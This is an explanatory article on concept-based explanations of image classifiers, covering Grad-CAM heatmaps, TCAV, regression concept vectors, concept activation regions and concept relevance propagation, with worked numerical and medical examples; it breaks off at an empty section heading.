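# Concept-based explanations of classifier decisions

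## Heatmaps, concepts and what a concept explanation adds

A concept-based explanation accounts for a classifier's output in terms of properties that people can name or recognise, such as a texture, an object part or a clinical sign. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, often medical ones, where a doctor may want to know the reasons for a prediction before acting on it. Researchers developed these explanations largely because they were dissatisfied with heatmaps, an older kind of explanation that overlays colour on the regions of an image that mattered most for a prediction.

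A classifier might label a frame from an endoscopy (a camera examination of the digestive tract) "abnormal" when the frame shows both a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall that can become cancerous) and the tip of an instrument. A heatmap for this prediction might put a red patch over the polyp and part of the instrument, leaving it unclear which one the classifier reacted to. A concept explanation could give separate maps for "polyp" and "instrument", each with a number for how much that concept counted towards the prediction. This would help a doctor judge the classifier, because an instrument is not a sign of disease and a system that reacts to one should worry the doctor. Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) produced both kinds of explanation for a real classifier of this sort in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*.

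### From pixels to a score

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which pass that grid through a series of layers. A convolutional layer holds a set of small templates, often three cells by three. Each template slides across the grid, and at every position the network multiplies the numbers underneath by the template's own numbers and adds up the results, so the sum is high where the patch resembles the template. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces negative sums with zero. Each template produces a new grid, called a channel, and the next layer applies its own templates to these channels. Channels near the input tend to respond to edges and textures, and deeper ones to shapes and parts of objects. The numbers in all these channels for a given image are called activations.

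The endoscopy classifier is a ResNet152, a standard network, pretrained on everyday photographs and trained further on images of the digestive tract. Its last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels. The network averages each channel over its grid, multiplies each of the 2,048 averages by a learned weight for "abnormal", and adds up the products and a constant. The total is the logit for "abnormal". "Normal" has its own weights and logit, and a final step turns the two logits into probabilities that sum to one (for example, logits of 2 and 0 become 88% and 12%). The classifier was right on 95.3% of test images from the collection it had trained on and 88.0% of images from other collections.

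Many explanation methods also need gradients. The gradient of a logit is the rate at which it changes when one of the numbers feeding into it changes slightly. If raising one activation by 0.01 raises the "abnormal" logit by 0.03, the gradient at that activation is 3. If the logit falls instead, the gradient is negative. The gradients for every activation, or every pixel, can be computed in one pass backwards from the output. Gradients describe only the effect of small changes, so a feature may have raised a logit a great deal and still have a gradient near zero because the output has levelled off.

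### What a heatmap leaves open

One of the most widely used recipes for a heatmap comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. The user picks a class $c$ and a convolutional layer, usually the last. The method computes the gradient of the class logit $y^c$ with respect to every activation $A^k_{ij}$, where $k$ is the channel and $i,j$ the position in its grid, and averages the gradients over the $Z$ positions to get one weight per channel:

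$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

A cell therefore has a high value when channels that raise the logit are active there. Cells with negative values probably belong to another class, and when Selvaraju and colleagues left them in, the maps sometimes spread beyond the object. The map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the networks they describe, and software enlarges it to the size of the image.

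Grad-CAM is popular largely because it requires no retraining or changes to the network. Explanations built on it helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both made the same predictions. Storås and colleagues consulted gastroenterologists, who generally found its maps easy to read.

Selvaraju and colleagues had already noticed, though, that one of their maps located a cat but did not show why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. They attributed this to low resolution and combined Grad-CAM with a sharper pixel-level method, which brought out the stripes. Most later writers think resolution is not the real problem. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) imagine a photograph of a red sports car that a classifier has tagged "positive". A heatmap would mark the car's pixels whether the classifier had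 responded to the presence of a car, to its being red or to its being sporty. Those are three different classifiers, and they would not all give a red bus the same label.

Heatmaps from real networks can also mark the same region for different predictions. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) examined a classifier that estimates age from faces. It placed one person in the group aged 3 to 7, another at 25 to 32 and another at over 60, and all three heatmaps marked the eye region. Their concept analysis linked the youngest prediction to large irides and round eyes, and the oldest to heavy wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs, along with a large nose.

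A common complaint about heatmaps is that they show where the evidence for a classifier's decision is, but not what it is. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) still gives this as the motivation for its method. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that people fill the gap by guessing. They can guess wrong. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), saliency maps failed to convey to people which concept a network relied on.

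Each heatmap also covers only one image. Kim and colleagues give the example of heatmaps for two cat photographs, with the ears brighter in one than in the other. To judge how much ears matter for "cat" in general, a reader has to look through many heatmaps and form an impression. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, warn that this invites confirmation bias.

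Heatmaps have also had trouble with faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. In their survey of the field, *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) cite work in which gradient-based maps sometimes stayed the same after the experimenters randomised the network. But they add that a better heatmap would still be an explanation in pixels.

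### What concepts promise

Concept explanations are meant to describe a classifier's decision in terms that people share, show where each concept appears in the image, measure how much it contributed to the prediction, and support statements about a whole class of images. Few methods do all four. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, set the last three as requirements for their method. For example, they want to know whether a network recognised a golf ball by its dimples or by its round shape, where in the image it detected the dimples, how much they added to the prediction, and whether they matter for golf balls generally.

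The most obvious appeal of a concept explanation to a doctor is its vocabulary. In *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary polyp classifier and one that works through 62 clinical concepts, and made Grad-CAM maps for both. The maps were much alike because both highlighted the polyp. For sessile serrated lesions, which are flat, pale precancerous growths that endoscopists often miss, the concept classifier also gave high values to "pale whitish surface", "indistinct borders" and "mucus cap", all signs that endoscopists use. Ji and colleagues present these cases as illustrations, not clinical validation. That caution seems right, because the target values for the concepts came from a model that matches images with text, and no doctor had annotated the images.

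Some concepts are not expressed in words. In the survey by Poeta and colleagues, a concept can be an attribute that people define in advance, a phrase from a written description of a class, a typical piece of a training image, or a cluster of similar samples that the network has formed. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) notes that a concept found without labels can be important to the model and still mean nothing to a person.

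### Presence and relevance

Two different numbers can appear next to a concept's name. Concept presence measures how strongly the concept is detected in an input, whether or not the decision depends on it. Concept relevance measures how much the concept contributes to the output.

A toy classifier with two channels shows how much a concept's presence in an image can differ from its effect on the decision. One channel responds to polyps and the other to instruments, and their average activations for the endoscopy frame are 3 and 4. The "abnormal" logit gives the polyp channel a weight of 2 and the instrument channel a weight of 0.1. The instrument is more strongly present than the polyp, but it adds only 0.4 to the logit, while the polyp adds 6. If the instrument channel's weight were −1, the same activation would lower the "abnormal" logit by 4.

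For this reason Vielhaben and colleagues draw two maps per concept, one showing where the concept is active and one showing what it adds to the class logit at each place. Elisha and colleagues also compute a presence map, then multiply it by a relevance map so that only regions where the concept is both present and relevant stand out. *SketchXplain* (2026), which explains classifications with sketches, takes presence from the network's concept prediction and importance from a separate weight. The distinction also matters when choosing example images, because Achtibat and colleagues found that the images that activate a channel most are not always the ones in which the network uses it most.

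Relevance can mean either sensitivity or contribution. In the toy classifier, one more unit of polyp activation raises the logit by 2, so the logit's sensitivity to the concept is 2. The polyp's contribution in this frame is 6. In a frame with no polyp, the sensitivity would still be 2, but the contribution would be zero.

### One image or a class, an old model or a new one

A local explanation concerns one input, as in "The polyp added 6 to the logit for this frame." A global explanation concerns a class or the whole model, as in "Polyps raise the logit for 'abnormal' frames in general." Some methods average local explanations to produce a global one. De Santis and colleagues, for example, take a concept's contribution in each of, say, 200 zebra images and report the mean. These averages are useful for auditing a classifier, but they can mislead about a single case. De Santis and colleagues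 single out mispredictions, where an analyst needs to know what went wrong with one image and the class average may not help.

The other choice is when to introduce the concepts. Post-hoc methods extract them from a trained classifier without changing it, while built-in explanations come from a classifier that computes concepts on the way to its decision. Post-hoc methods suit anyone who already has a working model, but Marconato and colleagues point out that the extracted concepts are not guaranteed to hold the same information as the activations they came from, so the explanation may misdescribe how the model works. With built-in concepts, the decision depends on the concept values by construction, but the part of the model that computes concepts from pixels is still a deep network, as hard to inspect as any other.

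### Meaning the same thing by the same word

A reader who sees a score labelled "polyp" assumes it is about polyps. Marconato and colleagues hold that people and a model can communicate through concepts only if a concept's name has the same, or nearly the same, meaning in the model as it has for people, and that "human-aligned" should require this. In their thought experiment, a person has a set of knobs that each change one thing in the scene, such as the polyp's size, the lighting or the instrument. Turning the polyp knob up should move the model's "polyp" value steadily in one direction, at least on average. Turning the other knobs while the polyp knob stays still should not change that value at all.

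A value that rises for both large polyps and bright reflections fails this test, even if it closely matches the polyp labels in a dataset where the two occur together. A value that depends only on polyps also fails if it rises, falls and rises again as the polyp grows, because nobody could tell what a given reading meant. The result also depends on the person, since "intraepithelial" is a working concept for a doctor but means nothing to most patients.

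There is little good evidence that alignment between people and models can be checked by comparing the image regions each relies on. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), which examines how interpretable large vision models are to people, found no significant link between a model's interpretability and the overlap of its important regions with those people attend to. One correlation was 0.14 with a p-value of 0.798, which is consistent with a sample of only about six models, so the study could easily have missed a real link. The paper suggests that interpretability depends on whether a model organises its features around the same broad categories as people do.

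### Four approaches

Researchers have gone about producing concept explanations in four main ways.

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), from Kim and colleagues, starts with example images that a user picks for a concept. It finds the direction in the activations that represents the concept, then counts how often a small change in that direction raises a class's logit.

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), from Achtibat and colleagues, traces a single prediction back through chosen channels of the network. It produces a heatmap and a relevance value for each channel, but people have to work out from example images what the channel stands for.

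Concept discovery searches a classifier's activations for recurring patterns without using concept labels, then measures what each pattern adds to the output. Vielhaben and colleagues take this approach, as does *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025).

Concept bottleneck models, such as the polyp classifier of Ji and colleagues, predict named concepts and then compute the decision from those predictions.

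In practice, people combine these methods. Storås and colleagues used concept activation vectors to decide which of the 2,048 channels to trace with CRP. Elisha and colleagues build such vectors from concepts that their software automatically proposes and finds in the images.

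## The case for testing concepts that people define

People checking a classifier often have a specific question. A doctor might want to know whether a system that grades eye disease responds to tiny bulges in the blood vessels. An auditor might ask whether a photo classifier associates aprons with women. Kim and colleagues designed TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) for questions like these.

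The main advantage of this approach is that users can choose the concepts after training, by supplying example images. The network doesn't have to change, the concept need not be one of its classes, and the images can come from anywhere, including an image search. The designers of a concept bottleneck model have to choose its concepts before training, but Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Concept Activation Regions* that for some tasks nobody knows in advance which concepts will matter. Concept discovery avoids that problem, but De Santis and colleagues note that it often misses a concept of interest even when the concept is important for the task.

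### From example images to a direction

Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" class. The user collects photos of striped things and a set of random photos, then picks one layer of the network. The layer's activations for each photo can serve as the coordinates of a point. If the layer has 512 channels on a 14-by-14 grid, each photo becomes a point in a space of 100,352 dimensions.

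If the layer represents stripes in a simple way, the points for the striped photos will lie mostly to one side of the others. The method trains a linear classifier, separate from the network, to find a flat boundary between the two groups, which would be a straight line if there were only two activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side. In the formulas below, $v_C^l$ is the CAV for concept $C$ at layer $l$, scaled to a length of one.

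Low accuracy on photos left out of the linear classifier's training suggests that the layer does not encode the concept linearly. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate at every layer of the network, while accuracy for people and objects rose in the deeper layers.

They also checked some CAVs by eye. When they sorted photos of stripes by how closely their activations aligned with a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs wear suits and ties. When they sorted necktie photos using a CAV for "model women", photos of women wearing neckties came first. A CAV reflects whatever its example images have in common, which may be more than the user intended. Sorting images this way is an easy check for that.

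In one test, thirty photos per concept from an image search were enough. Collecting them still takes time. The 2026 paper *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* examines how well AI-generated pictures can replace them.

Many newer methods skip the linear classifier and instead subtract the average activations of the other images from the average activations of the concept images. De Santis and colleagues and Elisha and colleagues both build their CAVs this way, and the formula in *E-TCAV* (2026) is equivalent when the labels are 0 and 1. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, cite an average speed-up of about 46 times.

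### Counting the images that respond

A CAV shows only that the network's activations differ between striped photos and others. The "zebra" logit might not depend on that difference at all. To find out, the method computes the sensitivity of the logit to a small step along the CAV:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l$$

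Here $f_l(x)$ stands for the activations that image $x$ produces at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the logit for class $k$. To compute the middle expression, we add a tiny amount of the CAV to the activations, rerun the rest of the network, and divide the change in the logit by the size of the step. The expression on the right gives the same number without a rerun, by multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the CAV and adding up the products. This number is called a directional derivative.

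In a layer with two activations, the CAV might be (0.8, 0.6). An image with gradient (3, −1) has a sensitivity of 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, so a step towards "striped" raises its zebra logit. Another image might have gradient (−1, 0.5) and a sensitivity of −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5, so the same step would lower its logit. The gradients differ between images because the later layers are not linear.

The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's images with positive sensitivity:

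$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of images in } X_k \text{ with positive } S}{\text{number of images in } X_k}$$

where $X_k$ is the set of images with label $k$. If 80 of 100 zebra photos have positive sensitivity to "striped", the score is 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if every one of those sensitivities were a hundred times smaller, so the number should not be read as the share of the decision that stripes account for. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that takes size into account. They chose the count because it is easy to interpret for a whole class.

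### Repeated runs and the test against 0.5

Any set of images, even a random one, will produce a CAV, and a meaningless CAV can still get a high score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the whole procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random photos each time. A meaningful concept should give similar scores across runs. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, the value expected if the direction had no consistent effect. They halve the usual significance threshold (a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses) and discard any CAV that fails.

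At one layer of GoogLeNet, a well-known photo classifier, "dotted" got an oddly high score for zebras, but the test rejected the CAVs at that layer. In all the CAVs that passed, "striped" was the most important of the textures for zebras.

A concept can pass the test even if its effect is small. If 500 runs gave a mean of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error would be about 0.007 and the result would be significant, even though the concept raised the logit for barely more than half the images.

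Later work has studied how many runs and random photos a user needs. Wenkmann and Garreau proved, under mild assumptions, that the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$ as the number of random photos $N$ grows. The variance of the TCAV score does not always fall with it, because an image whose sensitivity is close to zero can switch from counting as 1 to counting as 0 after a tiny change in the CAV. The usual remedy is to average over runs.

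Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, propose a different one. They estimate a single CAV from all the available examples and replace the yes-or-no count with a graded one:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

In this formula, $m$ is the number of images, $\tau_i$ is the uncertainty in the sensitivity of image $x_i$ from estimating the CAV, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the uncertainty is 0.2, an image with sensitivity 1.8 counts as almost exactly 1, but an image with sensitivity 0.1 counts as 0.69. If the estimation errors follow a bell curve, each term can be read as the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. Schnoor and colleagues argue that splitting the examples across many runs, as most users do, wastes some of the data.

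The user also has to pick a layer, and scores for the same concept can vary considerably between layers. *GCAV* (2025) builds one concept vector that covers several layers to reduce this variation.

### Comparing related concepts

CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions, so a high score for brown hair might only mean that hair matters. Kim and colleagues therefore train the linear classifier on one concept against the other, with no random photos. The resulting relative CAV shows whether an image's activations lean towards brown hair or black hair. With three textures, the contrast set for "striped" would combine the dotted and meshed images. A score from a relative CAV depends on which alternatives the user picked.

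Tests with relative CAVs on two popular networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, gave many of the results one would hope for: red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Other results pointed to bias, although neither network had gender or race among its class labels. "Female" was highly relevant to the "apron" class, and the scores for "ping-pong ball" confirmed an earlier finding that linked the class to one racial group. For "dumbbell", the concept "arms" was more important than the others tested, which fits with earlier work in which images generated from a dumbbell neuron showed an arm holding the weight.

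These findings support the method's usefulness, because few people would have thought to label aprons by gender before training a photo classifier. But agreement with common sense is weak evidence that a score is right, since a network can easily be using something other than the concept being tested.

### Tests with a known answer

To get firmer evidence, Kim and colleagues built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image. They trained four networks, each with a different level of caption noise. With no noise, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. At a noise level of 0.3, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word such as "rabbit" instead. A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption, or both.

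They then tested each network on images without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network could evidently classify the image from the picture alone. If accuracy fell sharply, the network had been relying on the captions. For each class they made one CAV from the pictures and another from the captions, with the pixels around the captions shuffled.

The TCAV scores followed the accuracy results closely. For cabs, all four networks depended more on the picture than on the caption, and the picture's score was high in each. For cucumbers, accuracy on images without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the picture's score.

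The ground truth here is only approximate, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because a network that does well without captions might still rely on them when they are present. De Santis and colleagues later ran a version in which the two cues conflict. They used the same three classes and added a tag, a coloured square with a letter, to none, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the training images, then tested each network on images with the wrong tag. TCAV did well on the network trained without tags. On the others it gave high scores to both the objects and the tags, even as accuracy on wrongly tagged images fell, a clear sign that the networks were relying more on the tags. TCAV seems better at detecting that a network has learned to link a concept to a class than at ranking two such links.

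More recently, in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained each of 16 skin-image classifiers to detect one of four features that dermatologists look for, such as pigmentation or visible blood vessels. They paired the training images so that the other features were nearly balanced. An accurate explanation should therefore rank the trained feature first.

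TCAV met the standard for 11 of the 16 networks. Four of the five failures were vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. TCAV therefore met the standard for 11 of the 12 convolutional networks, the kind it was designed for. That is a fairly good result, though the feature labels came from another model and not from doctors. A competing method, which edits one feature in a generated image and measures the change in the logit, met the standard for all 16.

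Rahman and colleagues also ran TCAV on a classifier trained with shuffled melanoma labels, which had nothing real to learn. Its largest TCAV effect was still 83% of the typical size for genuine melanoma classifiers. They tested only one such classifier, but the result suggests that users should run the same check before they trust a high score.

### What people could tell from saliency maps

In a second experiment with the captioned images, Kim and colleagues tested whether heatmaps could have given people the same information. They recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed each person saliency maps from one network, trained with either no caption noise or complete caption noise. Each person did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, they looked at four images with their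 maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales, and said how confident they were.

People shown the maps correctly identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference in importance between the picture and the caption or picked the wrong one. Whenever one kind of map led people to the right concept, the other kind did not. People were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right, which is worrying for anyone who would use such maps to approve a system.

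The experiment cannot show that people would have understood the networks better with TCAV, because the participants never saw any TCAV scores. It only compared their interpretations of the saliency maps with those scores. They might well have done better with TCAV, since people asked only which concept scored higher would be unlikely to misread "picture 0.9, caption 0.4". The test also covered just two kinds of saliency map, neither of them Grad-CAM.

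### A classifier for diabetic retinopathy

Diabetic retinopathy is a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. Doctors grade it from photos of the retina on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe) and look for different signs at different levels. Kim and colleagues used these signs as concepts when they applied TCAV to a network that predicts the grade, and they discussed the results with a medical expert.

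At level 4, the scores matched medical practice. They were high for the signs that doctors associate with that level and low for a sign irrelevant to it.

At level 1, mild disease, the score was high for microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the retina's blood vessels), which are typical of that level. It was also relatively high for another type of aneurysm, labelled HMA, which doctors regard as a sign of a higher level and which appears more often at level 2. The network often made a matching error, grading level 1 images as level 2. After seeing this, the doctor said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

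This is probably the best illustration of what the approach offers. An expert who knew nothing about the network's internals could see, in her own terms, a plausible reason for a known error and a way to fix it. But nobody retrained the network with less weight on HMA to check that the errors fell, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Concepts that come in degrees

Many medical signs are measurements. For example, a pathologist looking for breast cancer in a tissue sample checks how large the cell nuclei are and how irregular their texture is. A CAV needs a set of images with the concept and a set without it, so the user would have to choose an arbitrary cut-off for "large".

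Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, replace the linear classifier with a linear regression. For each example image they measure the concept, for instance the area of the nuclei in pixels, and look for the vector $v_c$ that best predicts the measurement $c(x)$ from the activations $\Phi_l(x)$:

$$c(x) = v_c \cdot \Phi_l(x) + \text{error}$$

This vector, a regression concept vector, points in the direction in which the measurement increases fastest. Two refinements help when there are far more activations than examples. One is to reduce each channel to a single number, its average or its maximum, before fitting. The other is ridge regression, which penalises large entries in the vector:

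$$v_c = \arg\min_{v} \; \lVert c(x) - v \cdot \Phi_l(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert v \rVert^2$$

A larger $\lambda$ means a stronger penalty. $R^2$ measures the quality of the fit on new images, replacing the linear classifier's accuracy used for a CAV. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the activations don't improve the prediction.

The sensitivity $S$ is the same directional derivative as before, with the new vector in place of the CAV. To summarise a class, Graziani and colleagues use a bidirectional score:

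$$Br = R^2 \times \frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the mean sensitivity over the class's images and $\hat\sigma$ is its standard deviation. The score is far from zero when the network encodes the measurement well and the sensitivities are similar across images. Its sign shows whether more of the concept pushes the output up or down. They then divide all the scores by the largest absolute value, so that they run from −1 to 1.

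They tried this on a network that labels patches of breast tissue as tumour or not, with 92% accuracy. The concept images were 300 patches in which people had outlined the nuclei by hand. In the deepest layer they tested, taking each channel's maximum raised the $R^2$ for nuclear area from 0.46 to 0.60. They dropped the shape measures, such as how elongated the nuclei were, which had low $R^2$ values. The table gives the scores for the rest.

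| Measurement of the nuclei | TCAV score | Bidirectional score |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Texture: contrast | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Texture: uniformity (angular second moment) | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Texture: correlation between neighbouring pixels | 0.01 | −1.00 |

Regular texture counts strongly against "tumour" and high contrast counts in favour, which fits the clinical view that irregular nuclei are a warning sign. Nuclear area, which is also in the grading guidelines, has only a small effect. Its two scores seem inconsistent, because the sensitivity is positive for only 34% of images but its average is above zero. This can happen if a minority of images have large positive sensitivities and the rest have small negative ones, which neither score would show alone.

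Graziani and colleagues hope such scores will help physicians check a network against their own guidelines, but they left a study with physicians for future work.

### Concepts that do not lie in one direction

Both CAVs and regression concept vectors assume that a concept corresponds to a single direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar give a reason to doubt this. Suppose a network distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Training encourages it to separate the four classes, but not to put the two striped animals on the same side of a line. The classes might sit at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras. A straight line can cut off any one corner, so the network can classify perfectly, but no straight line has both striped animals on one side and both plain ones on the other. A linear classifier would then do badly on "striped" even though the network keeps striped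 and plain animals in separate places.

Their alternative is a concept activation region, which can have a curved boundary or consist of several pieces. It requires only that points close together in the activation space mostly agree on whether the concept is present. To express closeness they use a kernel $\kappa$, a function that is large for nearby points and small for distant ones. The concept density at a point $h$ is its average closeness to the $N$ examples with the concept minus its average closeness to the $N$ examples without it:

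$$\rho^c(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa\big(h, h^{+}_n\big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa\big(h, h^{-}_n\big)$$

Here $h^+_n$ and $h^-_n$ are the activations of the examples with and without the concept. One could define the region as everywhere the density is positive. In practice, the method fits a support vector classifier, which draws a similar boundary using only some of the examples.

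A curved boundary has no single normal, so there is no CAV and no directional derivative. The score that replaces TCAV, called TCAR, is the fraction of a class's images that fall inside the region $H^c$:

$$\mathrm{TCAR}_k^c = \frac{|g(D_k) \cap H^c|}{|D_k|}$$

where $g(D_k)$ stands for the activations of all the images in class $k$. If 90 of 100 zebra images land in the "striped" region, the score is 0.9.

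Crabbé and van der Schaar compared the two approaches on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photos of birds. The curved boundaries recognised concepts in new examples substantially more accurately than the flat ones, especially in the last layers. The researchers also measured how well each score correlated with the proportion of a class that people had labelled as having the concept. The correlations were 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV on digits, 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeats, and 0.86 and 0.52 on birds.

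The accuracy result is good evidence that some concepts do not lie in one direction. The second comparison favors TCAR because it judges both methods against concept presence, which TCAR measures, whereas TCAV measures sensitivity. Crabbé and van der Schaar treat it as an error that TCAV links American crows with yellow wings, but a logit can be sensitive to a feature that never appears in the class's images. Conversely, TCAR would give a high score to a concept that is present in every image of a class but has no effect on the output.

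They also applied the method to a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, using records of 171,942 men. Doctors sort these cancers into five grades, and the grade was not one of the network's inputs. The activations still separated each grade from the others with 90% to 100% accuracy, and the network associated higher grades with higher mortality. The paper describes this as a network rediscovering medical knowledge, which is generous because doctors compute the grade from two Gleason scores (ratings of how abnormal the tissue looks) and the network had both as inputs. The paper also used flat boundaries here, so an ordinary CAV would probably have worked too.

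### Adding a location

TCAV does not show where in an image the network detected the concept, so it is hard to tell whether a high score for "striped" comes from the zebra or from a fence behind it. Several newer methods still use the user's examples to define the concept, but also produce a map of where the network detected it.

In Visual-TCAV, De Santis and colleagues compute a CAV as a difference of averages and then average it over positions, which leaves one weight $p_i^c$ for each channel. The concept map is the weighted sum of the channels $F_i$, with negative values set to zero:

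$$M^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i p_i^c F_i\Big)$$

This is the Grad-CAM formula with the CAV in place of the class gradients, so the map depends on the concept and not on any class. They rescale it so that 0 is a typical level in the negative examples and 1 is a typical level in the concept examples.

To find out how much the concept adds to a prediction, they use integrated gradients. This technique raises the activations from zero to their actual values in small steps (300 in their experiments) and accumulates the gradients along the way, so a feature still gets credit where the output has levelled off. It gives every channel a share of the logit at every position. After keeping only the positive shares and rescaling them to get $\widehat{IG}{}^k_i$, they combine the pieces:

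$$a^{c,k} = \sum_{\text{positions}} \hat M^c \odot \sum_i \hat p_i^c \, \widehat{IG}{}^k_i$$

The hats mark rescaled quantities, and $\odot$ means multiplying position by position. A position in the image therefore adds to the concept's score only if the concept is active there and the channels associated with the concept supported the class.

When one network misclassified an ox as a dalmatian, "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. TCAV could not have produced that explanation, because it scores whole classes. In the experiment with coloured tags, the new scores also tracked the networks' accuracy better than TCAV scores. Unexpectedly, the network trained entirely on tagged images ignored the "Z" tag and labelled anything without a "C" or "T" tag as a zebra. The new scores reflected this, with a score close to zero for the "Z" tag.

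The scores for different concepts do not add up to the whole prediction. Concepts such as "car" and "wheel" overlap, so some of the same evidence counts towards both. The user still has to think of the right concepts and find examples of them. *CE-FAM* (2025) reduces that work by using a model trained on images and text to link named concepts to weighted combinations of a classifier's channels, each with its own region in the image.

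## The case for tracing relevance through the model's own channels

TCAV can only score concepts that someone has collected example pictures of, so a user who doesn't suspect that a photo classifier reacts to watermarks won't test for them. Achtibat and colleagues start from the network instead. Earlier research had found that many channels, especially in deeper layers, respond to recognisable things such as fur or eyes, although nobody trained them to. If the network has already formed its own concepts, we can take one prediction, trace it back to the channels it came from, and then ask what those channels stand for.

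Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) traces relevance through a network's own channels without concept labels or changes to the network. On one graphics card, it explained an image in under a second, after 50 to 80 minutes of preparation for the whole network.

### Sharing out the logit

CRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a heatmap method from 2015. LRP starts with the logit of the class the user wants to explain and divides it among the units in the layer below (a unit is one position in one channel) according to how much each contributed. It then divides each unit's share, called its relevance, among the units in the next layer down, and so on until it reaches the pixels.

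Suppose unit $j$ receives input from several units $i$ in the layer below. Each of them supplies $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, its activation times a learned weight, and these inputs add up to $z_j$. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, the basic rule passes this much of it to unit $i$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Unit $i$ may feed many units in the layer above, so its own relevance $R_i$ is the sum of everything it receives from them. The fractions $z_{ij}/z_j$ add up to one for each $j$, so no relevance disappears between layers:

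$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j$$

This property is called conservation. It means that the relevance in any layer adds up to the logit, at least under the basic rule.

For a small example, imagine an endoscopy classifier whose last layer has just three channels, each reduced to a single number. Multiplying each activation by its weight for "abnormal" gives a logit of 6 + 2 − 2 = 6, which the rule divides like this:

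| Channel | Activation | Weight | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyp | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Instrument | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Healthy bowel lining | 2 | −1 | −2 |

The next step down works the same way. If a channel for round outlines contributed 2 to the polyp channel's activation of 3, and a channel for reddish texture contributed 1, then the outline channel receives 4 of the polyp channel's 6 units of relevance and the texture channel receives 2.

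Negative relevance is evidence against the class. Achtibat and colleagues found an example in a network that sorts faces into male and female. The network classified one woman's photo correctly, but the channels for shirt collars had negative relevance for "female", a sign that it had learned a stereotype about clothing.

The basic rule becomes unstable when large positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. Inputs of 5 and −4.9 add to 0.1, so the units supplying them would get 50 and −49 times the relevance of the unit above. Practical versions of LRP therefore use modified rules. One adds a small constant to the denominator, another counts only positive inputs, and a third, for the first layer, spreads relevance equally over all the inputs. Achtibat and colleagues use all three in different parts of the network. A channel's relevance depends partly on the choice of rules, and there is no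 single correct way to divide a logit.

### Following one channel

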